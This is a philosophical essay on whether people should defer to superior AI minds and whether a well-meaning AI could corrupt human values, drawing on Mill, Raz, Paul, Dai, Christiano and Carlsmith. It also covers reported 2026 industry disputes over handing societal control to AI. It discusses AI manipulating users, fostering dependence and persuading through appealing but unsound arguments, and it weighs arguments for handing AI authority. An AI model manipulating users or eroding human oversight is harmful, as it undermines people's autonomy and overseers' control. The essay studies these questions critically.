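John Stuart Mill gave a deeper reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that anyone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an "ape-like" talent for imitation. Such a person might live safely and well enough, but Mill asked what his worth as a human being would be. He saw exercising judgement as part of a good life as well as a means to it.

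This counts against Colin's AI as well as Gwen's, since Colin gave up a plan of life without exercising much judgement. It doesn't count against Nora's, which gave her more to think about. Mill accepted that adults learn from others, but he wanted them to interpret other people's experience for themselves. His argument is convincing about careers and marriages but much less so about train times, which most people are happy to leave to software. Other goods can outweigh autonomy. Few people would object if an AI tricked someone into staying on the phone until an ambulance arrived.

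### Choosing to be changed

Each nurse could at least begin the year by judging the plan by values they already held. It is harder to decide whether to accept an influence that would replace those values. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire and you must choose by midnight. Your friends who have become vampires love it and are sure you will too. But you can't know what it is like until you are one, and by then you will care about different things. Paul calls an experience **transformative** if it both teaches you something you could learn only by having it and changes your core preferences. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

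Suppose a woman is considering a lifelong partnership with a superior AI. By her present values, she would give that life 3 out of 10 and her current one 7. After ten years with the AI, she would give the partnership 9 and her old life 4. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether it is rational to use only the preferences one has beforehand when a choice would change them. Adding the two sets of scores would favour the partnership by 12 to 11, but it would count values that the AI had given her, so an AI could make any such total favour the partnership by making the user love it enough.

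The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies to Paul, including one from Elizabeth Harman, who thinks people can learn a good deal about parenthood by looking after a much younger sibling or watching a friend become a parent. Similarly, someone who has had a brilliant and attentive grandmother may have some idea of life with a superior mind. Such comparisons help people imagine the experience, but they don't resolve the problem that it would change their values.

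Conversation also differs from Dracula's offer because it has no deadline for deciding. Love often works the same way. One coffee or dinner with somebody doesn't transform you, but after thirty years together you may care about different things. Someone who talks with an AI every evening might never face a moment when she has to decide whether to let it change her. She could try it for a week first, but a week would reveal little about the effects of ten years, and after ten years she would be judging by her new values.

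In her 2014 book, Paul suggests choosing a transformative experience to discover who you will become. That is a good reason to travel or have a child, but it is less appealing if a company has already largely decided who you will become.

Agnes Callard offers a more hopeful account in *Aspiration* (2018). She thinks people often acquire new values through long effort rather than one big choice. In one of her examples, a student taking a music appreciation class can't yet hear what is good about a symphony, and may need the promise of chocolate to stay awake. But she suspects there is something to hear and wants to become someone who hears it. Callard calls her reasons **proleptic**, meaning they anticipate a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The student relies on a teacher but does much of the work herself, and she knows her present reasons are inadequate.

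This explains how a person's values can change without anyone else taking control. The boy who came to love poetry could have been an aspirant once he began trying to see what his teacher saw. An AI could help people as the teacher did. But Colin wasn't an aspirant, because he didn't set out to value nursing more or try to understand what he would be gaining.

Aspiration doesn't guarantee that the teacher is trustworthy. A recruit to a cult may also sense something valuable and work hard to understand it. A music student can compare her teacher with others, and she can hope that the teacher once learned to love music too. Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that AI has no such experience, because it lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Whether every future AI will lack consciousness is an open question, but Vallor is right that solving problems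 faster doesn't make a mind wiser. An AI might predict very well which life would suit Gwen without being a good guide to what is worth wanting.

### How an AI would differ from a human mentor

Parents are around nearly all the time, understand their small children far better than the children understand them, and are almost impossible to leave. An AI with these features would be more like a parent than a teacher. We accept these features in parents partly because they are temporary. Children grow up and meet other adults, and most parents want them to manage alone eventually. A company that earns money from continued use of its AI has a reason to want users to stay dependent on it.

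Constant presence is the easiest of these features to change. A mentor goes home, which gives the pupil time to disagree with her. An AI could also keep fixed hours and send no unprompted messages. Susser and colleagues add that people stop noticing technology they use all the time, so an occasional interruption might help them notice what it is doing.

Better design can only partly correct one-sided understanding. An AI may know when Gwen is tired and which arguments work on her, while she knows almost nothing about how it chooses its replies. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal documents, that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. A company could let Gwen see and delete what its AI has inferred about her, and ask what the AI left out of an answer. But this wouldn't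 enable her to understand a superior mind as well as it understands her.

One AI can advise millions of people at once, whereas a teacher who discourages too many pupils from studying medicine affects only one school. If an AI used by 300,000 nurses lowers the share who retrain as doctors from 2% to 1%, there will be 3,000 fewer new doctors, and no single conversation will look odd. Mill valued different "experiments of living" because people can learn from one another's results, and a single adviser could make those experiments more alike. Using many independently built AIs would help if they didn't all have the same slant.

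Whether companies own AIs depends on choices about law and business. A charity, a public body or the users could own an AI instead. These owners might still try to influence people, but they would have less reason to keep anyone talking for profit. Whoever ran the AI would need outside checks, since even a well-meaning owner could do to Nora what Gwen's AI did to Gwen.

How easily people can leave an AI also depends mostly on its design. Leaving a good mentor is hard, but people keep what they learned. An AI's users may lose years of shared history if they leave, unless the company lets them take their records elsewhere. The company can also end the relationship. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, major platforms responded to Chinese rules against engineering emotional dependence by removing companion features altogether, which cut off millions of users. The rules were meant to protect people's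 freedom, but some of those users may have wanted to keep the relationship.

Better design can't remove the difference in ability. Nora could check her AI's argument because it concerned fees and admission figures. The further an AI's reasoning went beyond hers, the less of it she could check, and the harder it would be to tell whether she was in her own position or Gwen's.

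## Should people defer to a mind that judges better than they do?

When Nora cannot check an AI's reasoning, she can still accept its conclusion because of where it came from, as most patients do with a doctor's diagnosis. **Deference** means letting another's judgement settle the matter because it is theirs, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. It differs from being persuaded, where the AI explains itself and Nora comes to see why it is right, and from taking advice, where she weighs its opinion along with her own.

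### The case for deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His **normal justification thesis** holds that an authority is legitimate when people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The members want the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that requires, so they will do better by following its rules.

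He also holds that the board's rule replaces the member's own reasons for and against water toys, which is known as **pre-emption**. The board has already considered those reasons. If the member obeyed only when the rule seemed right to her, she would again be relying on her own judgement and would lose the benefit of the board's.

Raz adds an independence condition, under which getting the right answer on a matter must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving them to the board. But most people would want to choose their own spouse even if a matchmaker had a better record.

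Linda Zagzebski applies the same reasoning to belief. *Epistemic Authority*, Baril's review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of that name, sets out the argument. We can't check our senses and memory without using them, so we have to trust them. Other people have similar faculties, so we should trust theirs too, and some people's are more reliable than ours. An **epistemic authority** is a person or thing whose judgement on a subject we should use in place of our own. Zagzebski includes thermometers and GPS systems, so a machine could qualify without understanding anything.

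Zagzebski thinks we should trust our own faculties because doubting them would put us at odds with ourselves, and she argues from there to trusting others. Baril objects that a reason to trust ourselves may not be a reason to trust anyone else. If you trusted yourself only because someone gave you a cupcake for it, that would be no reason to trust Joe, even if his faculties were just like yours. The objection is a good one, but the case for deferring to an AI can avoid it by resting on how often the AI is right.

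Some philosophers doubt that an AI could be an authority, because experts pass on their beliefs by telling people things, and an AI may have no beliefs or intentions. In a 2025 article on artificial epistemic authorities, Rico Hauswald replies that an authority doesn't have to pass on beliefs. That seems right, since a driver can sensibly follow a GPS without supposing that it believes anything.

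### What a disagreement tells you

Suppose Nora has to decide whether each of 1,000 patients needs to see a doctor today. She is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results should look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora right** | 665 patients | 35 patients |
| **Nora wrong** | 285 patients | 15 patients |

They disagree about 320 patients, and the AI is right about 285 of them:

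0.285 ÷ 0.320 ≈ 0.89

So when they disagree, the AI is right about 89% of the time. Nora would get 950 patients right by always following the AI and 700 by always following her own judgment. Compromising by tossing a coin whenever they disagree would get her only 825.

These results don't depend much on the errors being independent. If Nora were right about every patient the AI got wrong, the AI would still be right in 300 of their 350 disagreements, or 86%. If she were wrong about all of those patients too, the AI would be right every time they disagreed.

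It matters much more whether the percentages apply to the particular question. Nora may be right 99% of the time about whether her own sister is hiding pain. If the AI is still right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, it will be right in only 16% of their disagreements. So an AI's high average accuracy is a poor reason for people to defer to it on a subject they know unusually well.

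The table also shows a problem with pre-emption. When Nora and the AI agree, they are right about 665 of 680 patients, or 98%. Her opinion never changes which answer she should give, but it should affect how confident she is. If she let the AI's judgement replace her own reasons entirely, she would be 95% confident about every patient. Jäger (2015) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that pre-emption gives especially bad results when a person already agrees with an authority, because the person would have to discard good reasons for something they rightly believe.

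The AI's answer is five times as likely to be wrong when Nora disagrees with it as when she agrees. In a typical case she shouldn't overrule it on her own, but her disagreement is a good reason to ask a doctor. She should also write down her own answer before she sees the AI's, and keep it from the AI. Otherwise, if the chatbot tends to agree with its user, their agreement would be nearly worthless as evidence.

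### Recognising an expert

All these calculations assume Nora knows how accurate the AI is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can tell which experts to trust when she lacks the knowledge to judge what they say. He suggested she could listen to rival experts argue, see how many other experts agree with each of them, check their credentials, look for conflicts of interest and examine their track records.

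Listening to arguments is a poor way to assess a superior machine mind. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI persuaded people better than the humans did, and its listeners were bad at noticing false claims. Counting supporters also has a weakness, as Goldman himself pointed out, because a hundred people who repeat whatever a guru tells them add nothing to the guru's word. Five chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of five independent doctors.

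Track records are the most promising of Goldman's tests. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Nora could similarly find out within weeks which patients had needed a doctor. She couldn't check advice about whether to have children this way, because she would never see how her life would have gone if she had chosen differently.

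Placani argues that even when an authority seems to pass Raz's test, people may have reason only to act *as if* it is legitimate, without believing it. Acting this way is enough for sorting patients, because Nora can stop using the AI if the results get worse, but it is a much weaker basis for a decision she can't reverse.

### Catching its mistakes

Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves people with no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Suppose the AI says that a man with crushing chest pain can wait until Monday. If its judgement has replaced Nora's own reasons, what she knows about heart attacks no longer counts, and she sends him home. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions as evidence alongside everything else we know.

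Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones gives a partial answer. A sum of thirty numbers can be off by thousands without anyone noticing. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, we can tell the total is wrong without redoing the sum. Nora could likewise follow the AI in general and still refuse to make a clear mistake, such as sending away the man with chest pain.

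Suppose she overrules the AI for only 20 of her 1,000 patients, where something looks plainly wrong, and is right about 15 of them. The AI would have been right about five of those 20, so she gets 960 right overall instead of 950. She can do better this way than she or the AI would alone, but only if she can recognise plain mistakes. That skill might fade if she relied on the AI for years, though the evidence from doctors is mixed.

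The nurse's help would be worth less as the AI improved. If it made one mistake per 1,000 patients, nearly all her corrections would be errors. But its record would cover only its past behavior, and a faulty update or a dishonest owner could suddenly change how it behaved. The best protection would probably be a separate team that regularly tested the AI on cases with known answers, because one nurse sees too few cases to notice a small change.

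If we reject pre-emption, it is less clear what an expert's opinion requires of us. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines this question. Nora's case suggests that she could be at fault for ignoring the AI even if she isn't obliged to believe it. If she overruled it 320 times because she preferred her own opinion, 285 patients would get the wrong answer.

### Right and wrong

Moral questions are harder because people often disagree about what a correct answer would be. If an AI says that assisted dying should be legal and 60 of 100 assessors mark this correct, its score of 60% measures how many assessors share that opinion, and a different panel could give a different score. Some moral questions have an agreed answer, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but a perfect record on those is weak evidence that an AI judges assisted dying well. An AI might still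 help a great deal with factual questions, such as how assisted dying laws have worked elsewhere.

Even if moral questions have right answers and an AI knows them, people who simply accept its answers would lack moral understanding, on Alison Hills's account. In her 2009 example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but a friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes this because she trusts the friend. If the friend is right, Eleanor now has a true belief, but she can't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out for herself whether the same reasons apply to leather. Hills thinks moral understanding requires these abilities, and that people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons.

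Defenders of moral deference reply that acting rightly matters more. David Enoch describes someone who tends to support his country's wars when they begin, and later concludes that a more sceptical friend was right. When the next war starts, he has good reason to defer to the friend. If he insists on his own judgement, he gives his moral independence priority over the people who might be killed.

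Enoch's argument is persuasive when a mistake would harm other people and the decision can't wait. But it is a much stronger argument for deferring on a particular decision than for deferring for life. Eleanor can give up meat today and spend the next month finding out why she should. If she never finds out, she will have to ask her friend again about leather, eggs and silk.

Zagzebski thinks people can have moral and religious authorities too, and that a whole community can be one. Baril doubts this, because working out such beliefs for oneself seems to be an important part of living well. Zagzebski's test is whether deferring would give a person beliefs that better survive her conscientious reflection, and for some people, the beliefs they work out themselves might survive it better. The test would be unreliable for someone who does most of her reflecting with the AI, since the AI could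 influence the result.

### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry have recently argued over whether whole societies should defer to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that machines will take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. He said he despised the consensus. Ball published the argument in November as his personal view in *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

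On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributes this to people familiar with internal discussions. These employees argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Similarly, they say, people should drive far less once self-driving cars are safer.

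Mills also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. But Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

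Other executives had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman had called giving up all agency and control in return for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

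On the day Axios published its report, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

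Amodei also distinguished letting AI govern a society from letting it complete a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea". He thought that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish would often be desirable, but that society might need to limit how far AI builds its own successors. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

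Commentators disagree about how to read the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI whenever it writes code for them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites one writer's estimate, not a survey result, that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover.

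The executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, because Altman, Wang and Amodei all reject handing society over to AI. All three have commercial reasons to reassure the public, and Anthropic had made its stock market debut only a week earlier. The views reported among Anthropic's staff differ more, though we can't tell from anonymous accounts how many people hold them or which decisions those people have in mind.

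### Better results and the right to rule

The argument for a handover applies something close to Raz's normal justification thesis to a whole society. The comparison with self-driving cars makes the argument look stronger than it is. Passengers choose where the car goes, and researchers can count crashes. A government has to choose its goals as well as how to reach them, for instance whether to spend money on pensions or schools, and there is no agreed way to measure how good those choices are.

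A perfect record of judgement wouldn't by itself give an AI the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements give us reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give us reasons to act. A surgeon may be correct that you need an operation, but she has no right to operate if you are a competent adult and you refuse.

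In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz argues that Raz's thesis fails to explain what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to keep its library rather than build a swimming pool. An AI correctly predicts that the pool would make the residents happier, so the mayor builds it. The residents get the better result, but the mayor has still wronged them by ignoring the vote. Raz could fairly answer that his independence condition protects decisions like this one, but that would mean accuracy alone can't settle who should decide.

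Good results sometimes matter more than having a say in the decision. If an AI detected that a dam was about to burst, few people would want it to wait for a referendum before opening the floodgates. But residents could decide in advance to let it do so, and could reverse that decision after the emergency.

Perhaps a society could make a wider handover legitimate by voting for it. Consent theorists think people can give an authority the power to impose duties on them. John Locke limited this power, since he thought nobody could consent to let a government destroy or enslave them. David Hume doubted that people consent to a government just by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

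Hume's objection would apply especially to later generations. Suppose a country votes in 2030 to let an AI run its ministries, with a right to reverse the decision in 2050. By then, nobody might still know how to manage the electricity grid or the hospitals. Young people who had never voted for the arrangement could end it only by suffering terrible harm, so their putting up with it would be poor evidence that they consented.

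A country could also reach that point without a vote. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear when the task is developing a cancer drug, but less clear when a council lets AI plan the bus routes, choose which benefit claims to investigate and draft the budget. Each of these is a task, but together they make up much of the council's work. The councillors would still govern if they set the aims, understood the main trade-offs and sometimes sent a budget back. If they approved every draft because they couldn't follow it, they would still hold office but would have handed over most of their power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

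Mowshowitz thinks AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no workable plan for avoiding one. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Ball is more hopeful. He points out that believers in the silent consensus would have expected today's AI to put far more people out of work than it has. But he concedes he could be wrong, especially if companies run entirely by AI start outcompeting those run by people. Managers would then have a strong reason to stop overruling their AI, whatever they thought about who should be in charge.

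## Could a well-meaning superior AI corrupt human values?

**Value corruption** is a change in someone's values that they would reject under good conditions for reflection. For example, a man may come to care more about betting than about his children. The betting company set out to profit from him, and most fears about AI likewise involve somebody who wants to exploit us. But an AI that sincerely tried to please people might corrupt their values too. The computer engineer Wei Dai described how this could happen in his 2018 post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*.

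### Dai's two problems

Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. A program that recognises cats in ordinary photographs may misidentify one after someone alters a few carefully chosen pixels. Researchers call such inputs **adversarial examples**. Dai thinks human values probably have similar weak points, because people developed their sense of what is good in a narrow range of situations. Outside that range, their judgements may be close to random.

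Replying to a reader of another of his posts, he imagines a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. It is hard to say whether the player may switch the game off. Saving it first might help, but she might never intend to resume it. Identical creatures might also be living in another copy of the game. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

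A sincere AI could lead people into such situations. It might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop, or offer them pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games. By searching for whatever people like most, it would in effect be searching for weak points in their judgement. If they asked it for moral arguments, it could honestly offer some that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai suspects that ineffective charities already benefit from such a weak point, because donors feel they are helping even when the charities do little good.

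The second problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation. If many people own powerful AIs, some will use them to shift other people's values in their own favour. Dai thinks manipulating people this way is easier than protecting them from it. An AI that tries to convert people can check whether they have accepted the new values, and learn from the result. A protective AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. It could block all outside messages, even those from other humans, who might be repeating what an AI had told them, but then its user could no longer learn from anyone else.

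Some people would accept that trade-off. A zealot who cares only about the glory of his god can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind, but someone who is unsure of her values needs to keep listening. The people most willing to learn would therefore be the easiest to manipulate.

One commenter replied that this is just one of many harms competing superintelligent AIs could do, and that avoiding the competition matters more. That may be right about the second problem, but avoiding competition wouldn't solve the first, which could arise with only one AI and no enemies.

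### An illustration with 1,000 arguments

A simple model shows how an AI could mislead someone without trying to. The numbers are invented. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 arguments about how to live and shows its user the one she will find most appealing, where

appeal = soundness + charm

Charm is anything that attracts her but has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, such as a flattering conclusion or a moving story. The model assumes that:

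- soundness and charm both follow normal distributions with an average of 0, and are independent of each other
- soundness has a standard deviation of 1, and charm has a standard deviation of k
- the arguments are independent of one another, and the AI predicts their appeal perfectly.

The expected soundness of the most appealing argument is then

m ÷ √(1 + k²)

where m is the expected highest value among 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.24. If charm has three times the spread of soundness, k is 3 and the result is 3.24 ÷ √10, or about 1.0. The soundest of the 1,000 arguments has an expected soundness of 3.2. The user gets much less than that because soundness accounts for only a tenth of the variance in appeal, so the winner is mostly charm.

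This result is milder than Dai feared, since the winning argument is still usually sounder than average. But it has about a one-in-seven chance of being less sound than average, even though she finds it the most convincing of all. Expanding the search to a million arguments raises the expected soundness of the most appealing one only to 1.5, while that of the soundest rises to 4.9.

The outcome is much worse if charm and soundness are negatively correlated, as they might be if comforting conclusions tend to have weaker support. With a correlation of −0.5, the winning argument's expected soundness is about −0.6, so the user would do better to pick an argument at random, and a harder search would make things worse. Nobody has measured this correlation for moral arguments, but in the political experiments the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

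### How urgent is it?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seems. He expects people's quick moral judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but people can also reason step by step and notice when they don't understand a situation well enough. Explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike those where humans evolved, whereas image-recognition programs can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right.

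Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that this often protects people from human manipulators. But he said both can fail at once, especially when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and gave Nazism and cults as possible examples. He doubted that the same defences would hold against a far more capable persuader.

Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. If someone's grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, the commenter argued, the gut feeling that this is wrong is a valuable safety check. That is surely true, but instinct is much less help with the creatures in the computer game.

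An AI with good values might dislike corrupting people and, being cleverer than Dai, might foresee the danger. Dai replied that not everyone shares his concern, so their AIs might not share it either. He also argued that even a careful AI might not know what its user would want in a strange new situation, and that explaining the options to her might change what she wanted. If it never asked, it would have to settle for many poor choices that merely looked safe. This second reply is Dai's best, because it applies to an AI that understands the problem and still can't easily avoid it.

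Shah also suggested that researchers who improve safety step by step as AI advances can leave this problem for later. That makes sense if better AI will help to solve it, but it assumes that people's values will still be uncorrupted at that point. By then, people might be relying on the AI's help to judge whether their values are sound.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. He and Dai mainly disagree about how much value poor deliberation would lose. In the comments on Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Dai guessed that people would easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid.

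Nobody can check these figures, but even Christiano's would be an enormous loss. He rated the problem as about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that it gets between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. His lower figure seems to depend on people eventually giving up bad ideas. Dai was less hopeful, partly because people close to him had become certain of political falsehoods and he couldn't change their minds. His examples show that sensible people can go wrong, but we can't tell from them whether the error will last. Christiano worries most that people will use AI to make their current views permanent before they have had time to reconsider.

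### What would a better-informed you want?

A woman might lose her contempt for immigrants after months of talking with an AI. Her old self might have resisted this change in her values, but most of us would call it an improvement. To tell improvement from corruption, we need to know what counts as good conditions for reflection.

The philosopher Peter Railton offered one answer in 1986. He argued that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they knew all the facts and reasoned without error. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. With full knowledge and sound reasoning, Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

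Michael Smith has a similar account of what people have reason to do. In one of his examples, a squash player has just lost badly and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would calmly shake his opponent's hand. But his fully rational self would advise him to leave at once, because in his anger he might hit the winner with his racket if he went over. So the fully rational self gives advice suited to the person as he actually is. Smith also thinks that all fully rational people would agree on what someone should do in given circumstances, which is a much stronger claim than we need for Lonnie.

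By this standard, an AI corrupts someone if it gives her values that her ideal self would advise her against. Connie Rosati objects that a person's ideal self might be a stranger to her. Norlin (1995), who reviewed Rosati's article, discusses a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser would need empathy to understand fully how this hurts them. But if she lacks empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

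Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. It would have to appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, but appreciating each takes a different sort of person. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both might lack the personality needed to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown the adviser to be impossible. He adds that a theory could ask only what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This more modest standard works well for Lonnie, but it is less useful for judging a superior machine mind, which might change a person's values for reasons she can't grasp. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts people's ideals as part of what motivates them. On this view, if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen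 to a kinder self.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed **coherent extrapolated volition**, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI's goal would be to act on the wishes these idealised people agreed on. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes this as the long-standing proposal for telling an AI what "human values" means, and offers an alternative.

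The proposal has an advantage over simply pleasing people. If the AI worked from people as they were before it influenced them, it would gain nothing by making them easier to please. But the AI would need a method for extrapolating their wishes, and the result might depend on which method it used.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is one right method for idealizing a person's values. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant self shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny flowing machines that compute something he has no concept for. It says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. When he says he is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, it warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his giant self has found something precious or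 gone badly wrong, and he isn't sure that the question has an answer.

People have many conflicting desires, so an idealising process must decide which ones take priority. If people had one clear goal, the process could keep it fixed and only correct their mistakes about how to achieve it. With conflicting desires, the outcome might depend on the order in which someone reads books or meets people. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would make her an egoist too has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it.

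A person could use her present preferences to choose the idealising process, but those preferences might be mistaken. If she asks which process her ideal self would choose, her reasoning is circular, since a brainwashed person may also approve of brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their possible selves as advisers but must sometimes choose their values for themselves.

He accepts that most of these selves might still agree on a lot. Hardly any, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. This agreement is enough to identify clear corruption, such as an addiction that almost any well-informed version of the person would regret. It helps much less when a superior mind recommends something nobody has wanted before.

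### Discovery or loss?

Imagine that after fifty years of living with AI, most people no longer think their own children should matter more to them than strangers' children. They are content with this, although their grandparents would have been appalled.

A moral realist thinks there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If complete impartiality is correct, the realist can call the change a discovery, whatever the grandparents would have felt. If it is wrong, the change is a mistake even if everyone would endorse it after reflection. An anti-realist denies that such facts exist and so can judge the change only by somebody's values. Many anti-realists would ask whether the grandparents would have accepted the change if they had been better informed. If not, it was a loss by the grandparents' standards and perhaps a gain by their grandchildren's.

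Both sides could still agree about what people would conclude if they reflected. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* describes a realist and an anti-realist who both expect all humans to arrive at the same ideals but disagree about whether those ideals are true. *Science informed normativity* recommends asking how far people's views about right and wrong converge as their understanding improves. This question is more practical, but the answer would mean little if everyone had reflected with the same AI, because they might have converged on its opinions.

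In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. A council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. There may be no fact about whether ants would want this, since they would have to become very different creatures to understand the offer. We might be in a similar position if a superior mind tried to work out what we would want.

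Conitzer thinks moral realists have more reason to be comfortable trusting a superintelligent AI, because there would be a right answer and the AI would be more likely than us to find it. But he asks whether we would accept that answer if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) doubts that most people would converge on the right values, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may seem so alien that people refuse to follow it, or even to learn what it is. If it is false, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who decided to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences were best.

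Forethought also describes someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight, and would spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. That isn't obviously irrational, because you can predict that you would change your mind without having the reasons that would change it.

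### Safeguards for reflection

People can try to protect the conditions in which they reflect without first agreeing on a theory of corruption. Christiano wants people to change themselves only a little at a time. They would keep living recognisably human lives and talking with each other, while their AIs earned money and kept them safe. This assumes that the AIs can compete on people's behalf without steering them, and that people who wait won't lose out to those who rush. Slow change can also go unnoticed. Dai fears that standards of reasoning could drift as fashions do, particularly if being wrong no longer had consequences for people.

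Another safeguard is to consult several independent advisers. Suppose nine advisers rate all 1,000 arguments in the illustration, and each adviser is susceptible to different charms. Averaging their ratings reduces the spread of charm from 3 to 3 ÷ √9 = 1, and the expected soundness of the top-rated argument rises from 1.0 to 3.24 ÷ √2, or about 2.3. If the same charms work on all nine advisers, the expected soundness stays at 1.0. Chatbots may well share weaknesses, so a sceptical relative could be more useful than a ninth chatbot.

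People could also spend periods without AI to see whether they keep their new values when nothing reinforces them. This test assumes that bad influences wear off faster than good ones, which is often false of addictions. It also requires a place where AI hasn't already shaped everyone's values. A month away from AI would be a weak test for someone whose friends had all spent years talking with the same one, so some communities might have to avoid AI for much longer.

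Carlsmith discusses a test that could help in the meantime. A method of persuasion is less trustworthy if it would have worked whatever its message. Researchers could ask an AI to argue for opposite values to two similar groups, and if it converted both equally well, its success would be little evidence for either set of values. But the test shouldn't be used to reject every value that could have been different, since most people who love their home town would have loved another one if they had grown up there.

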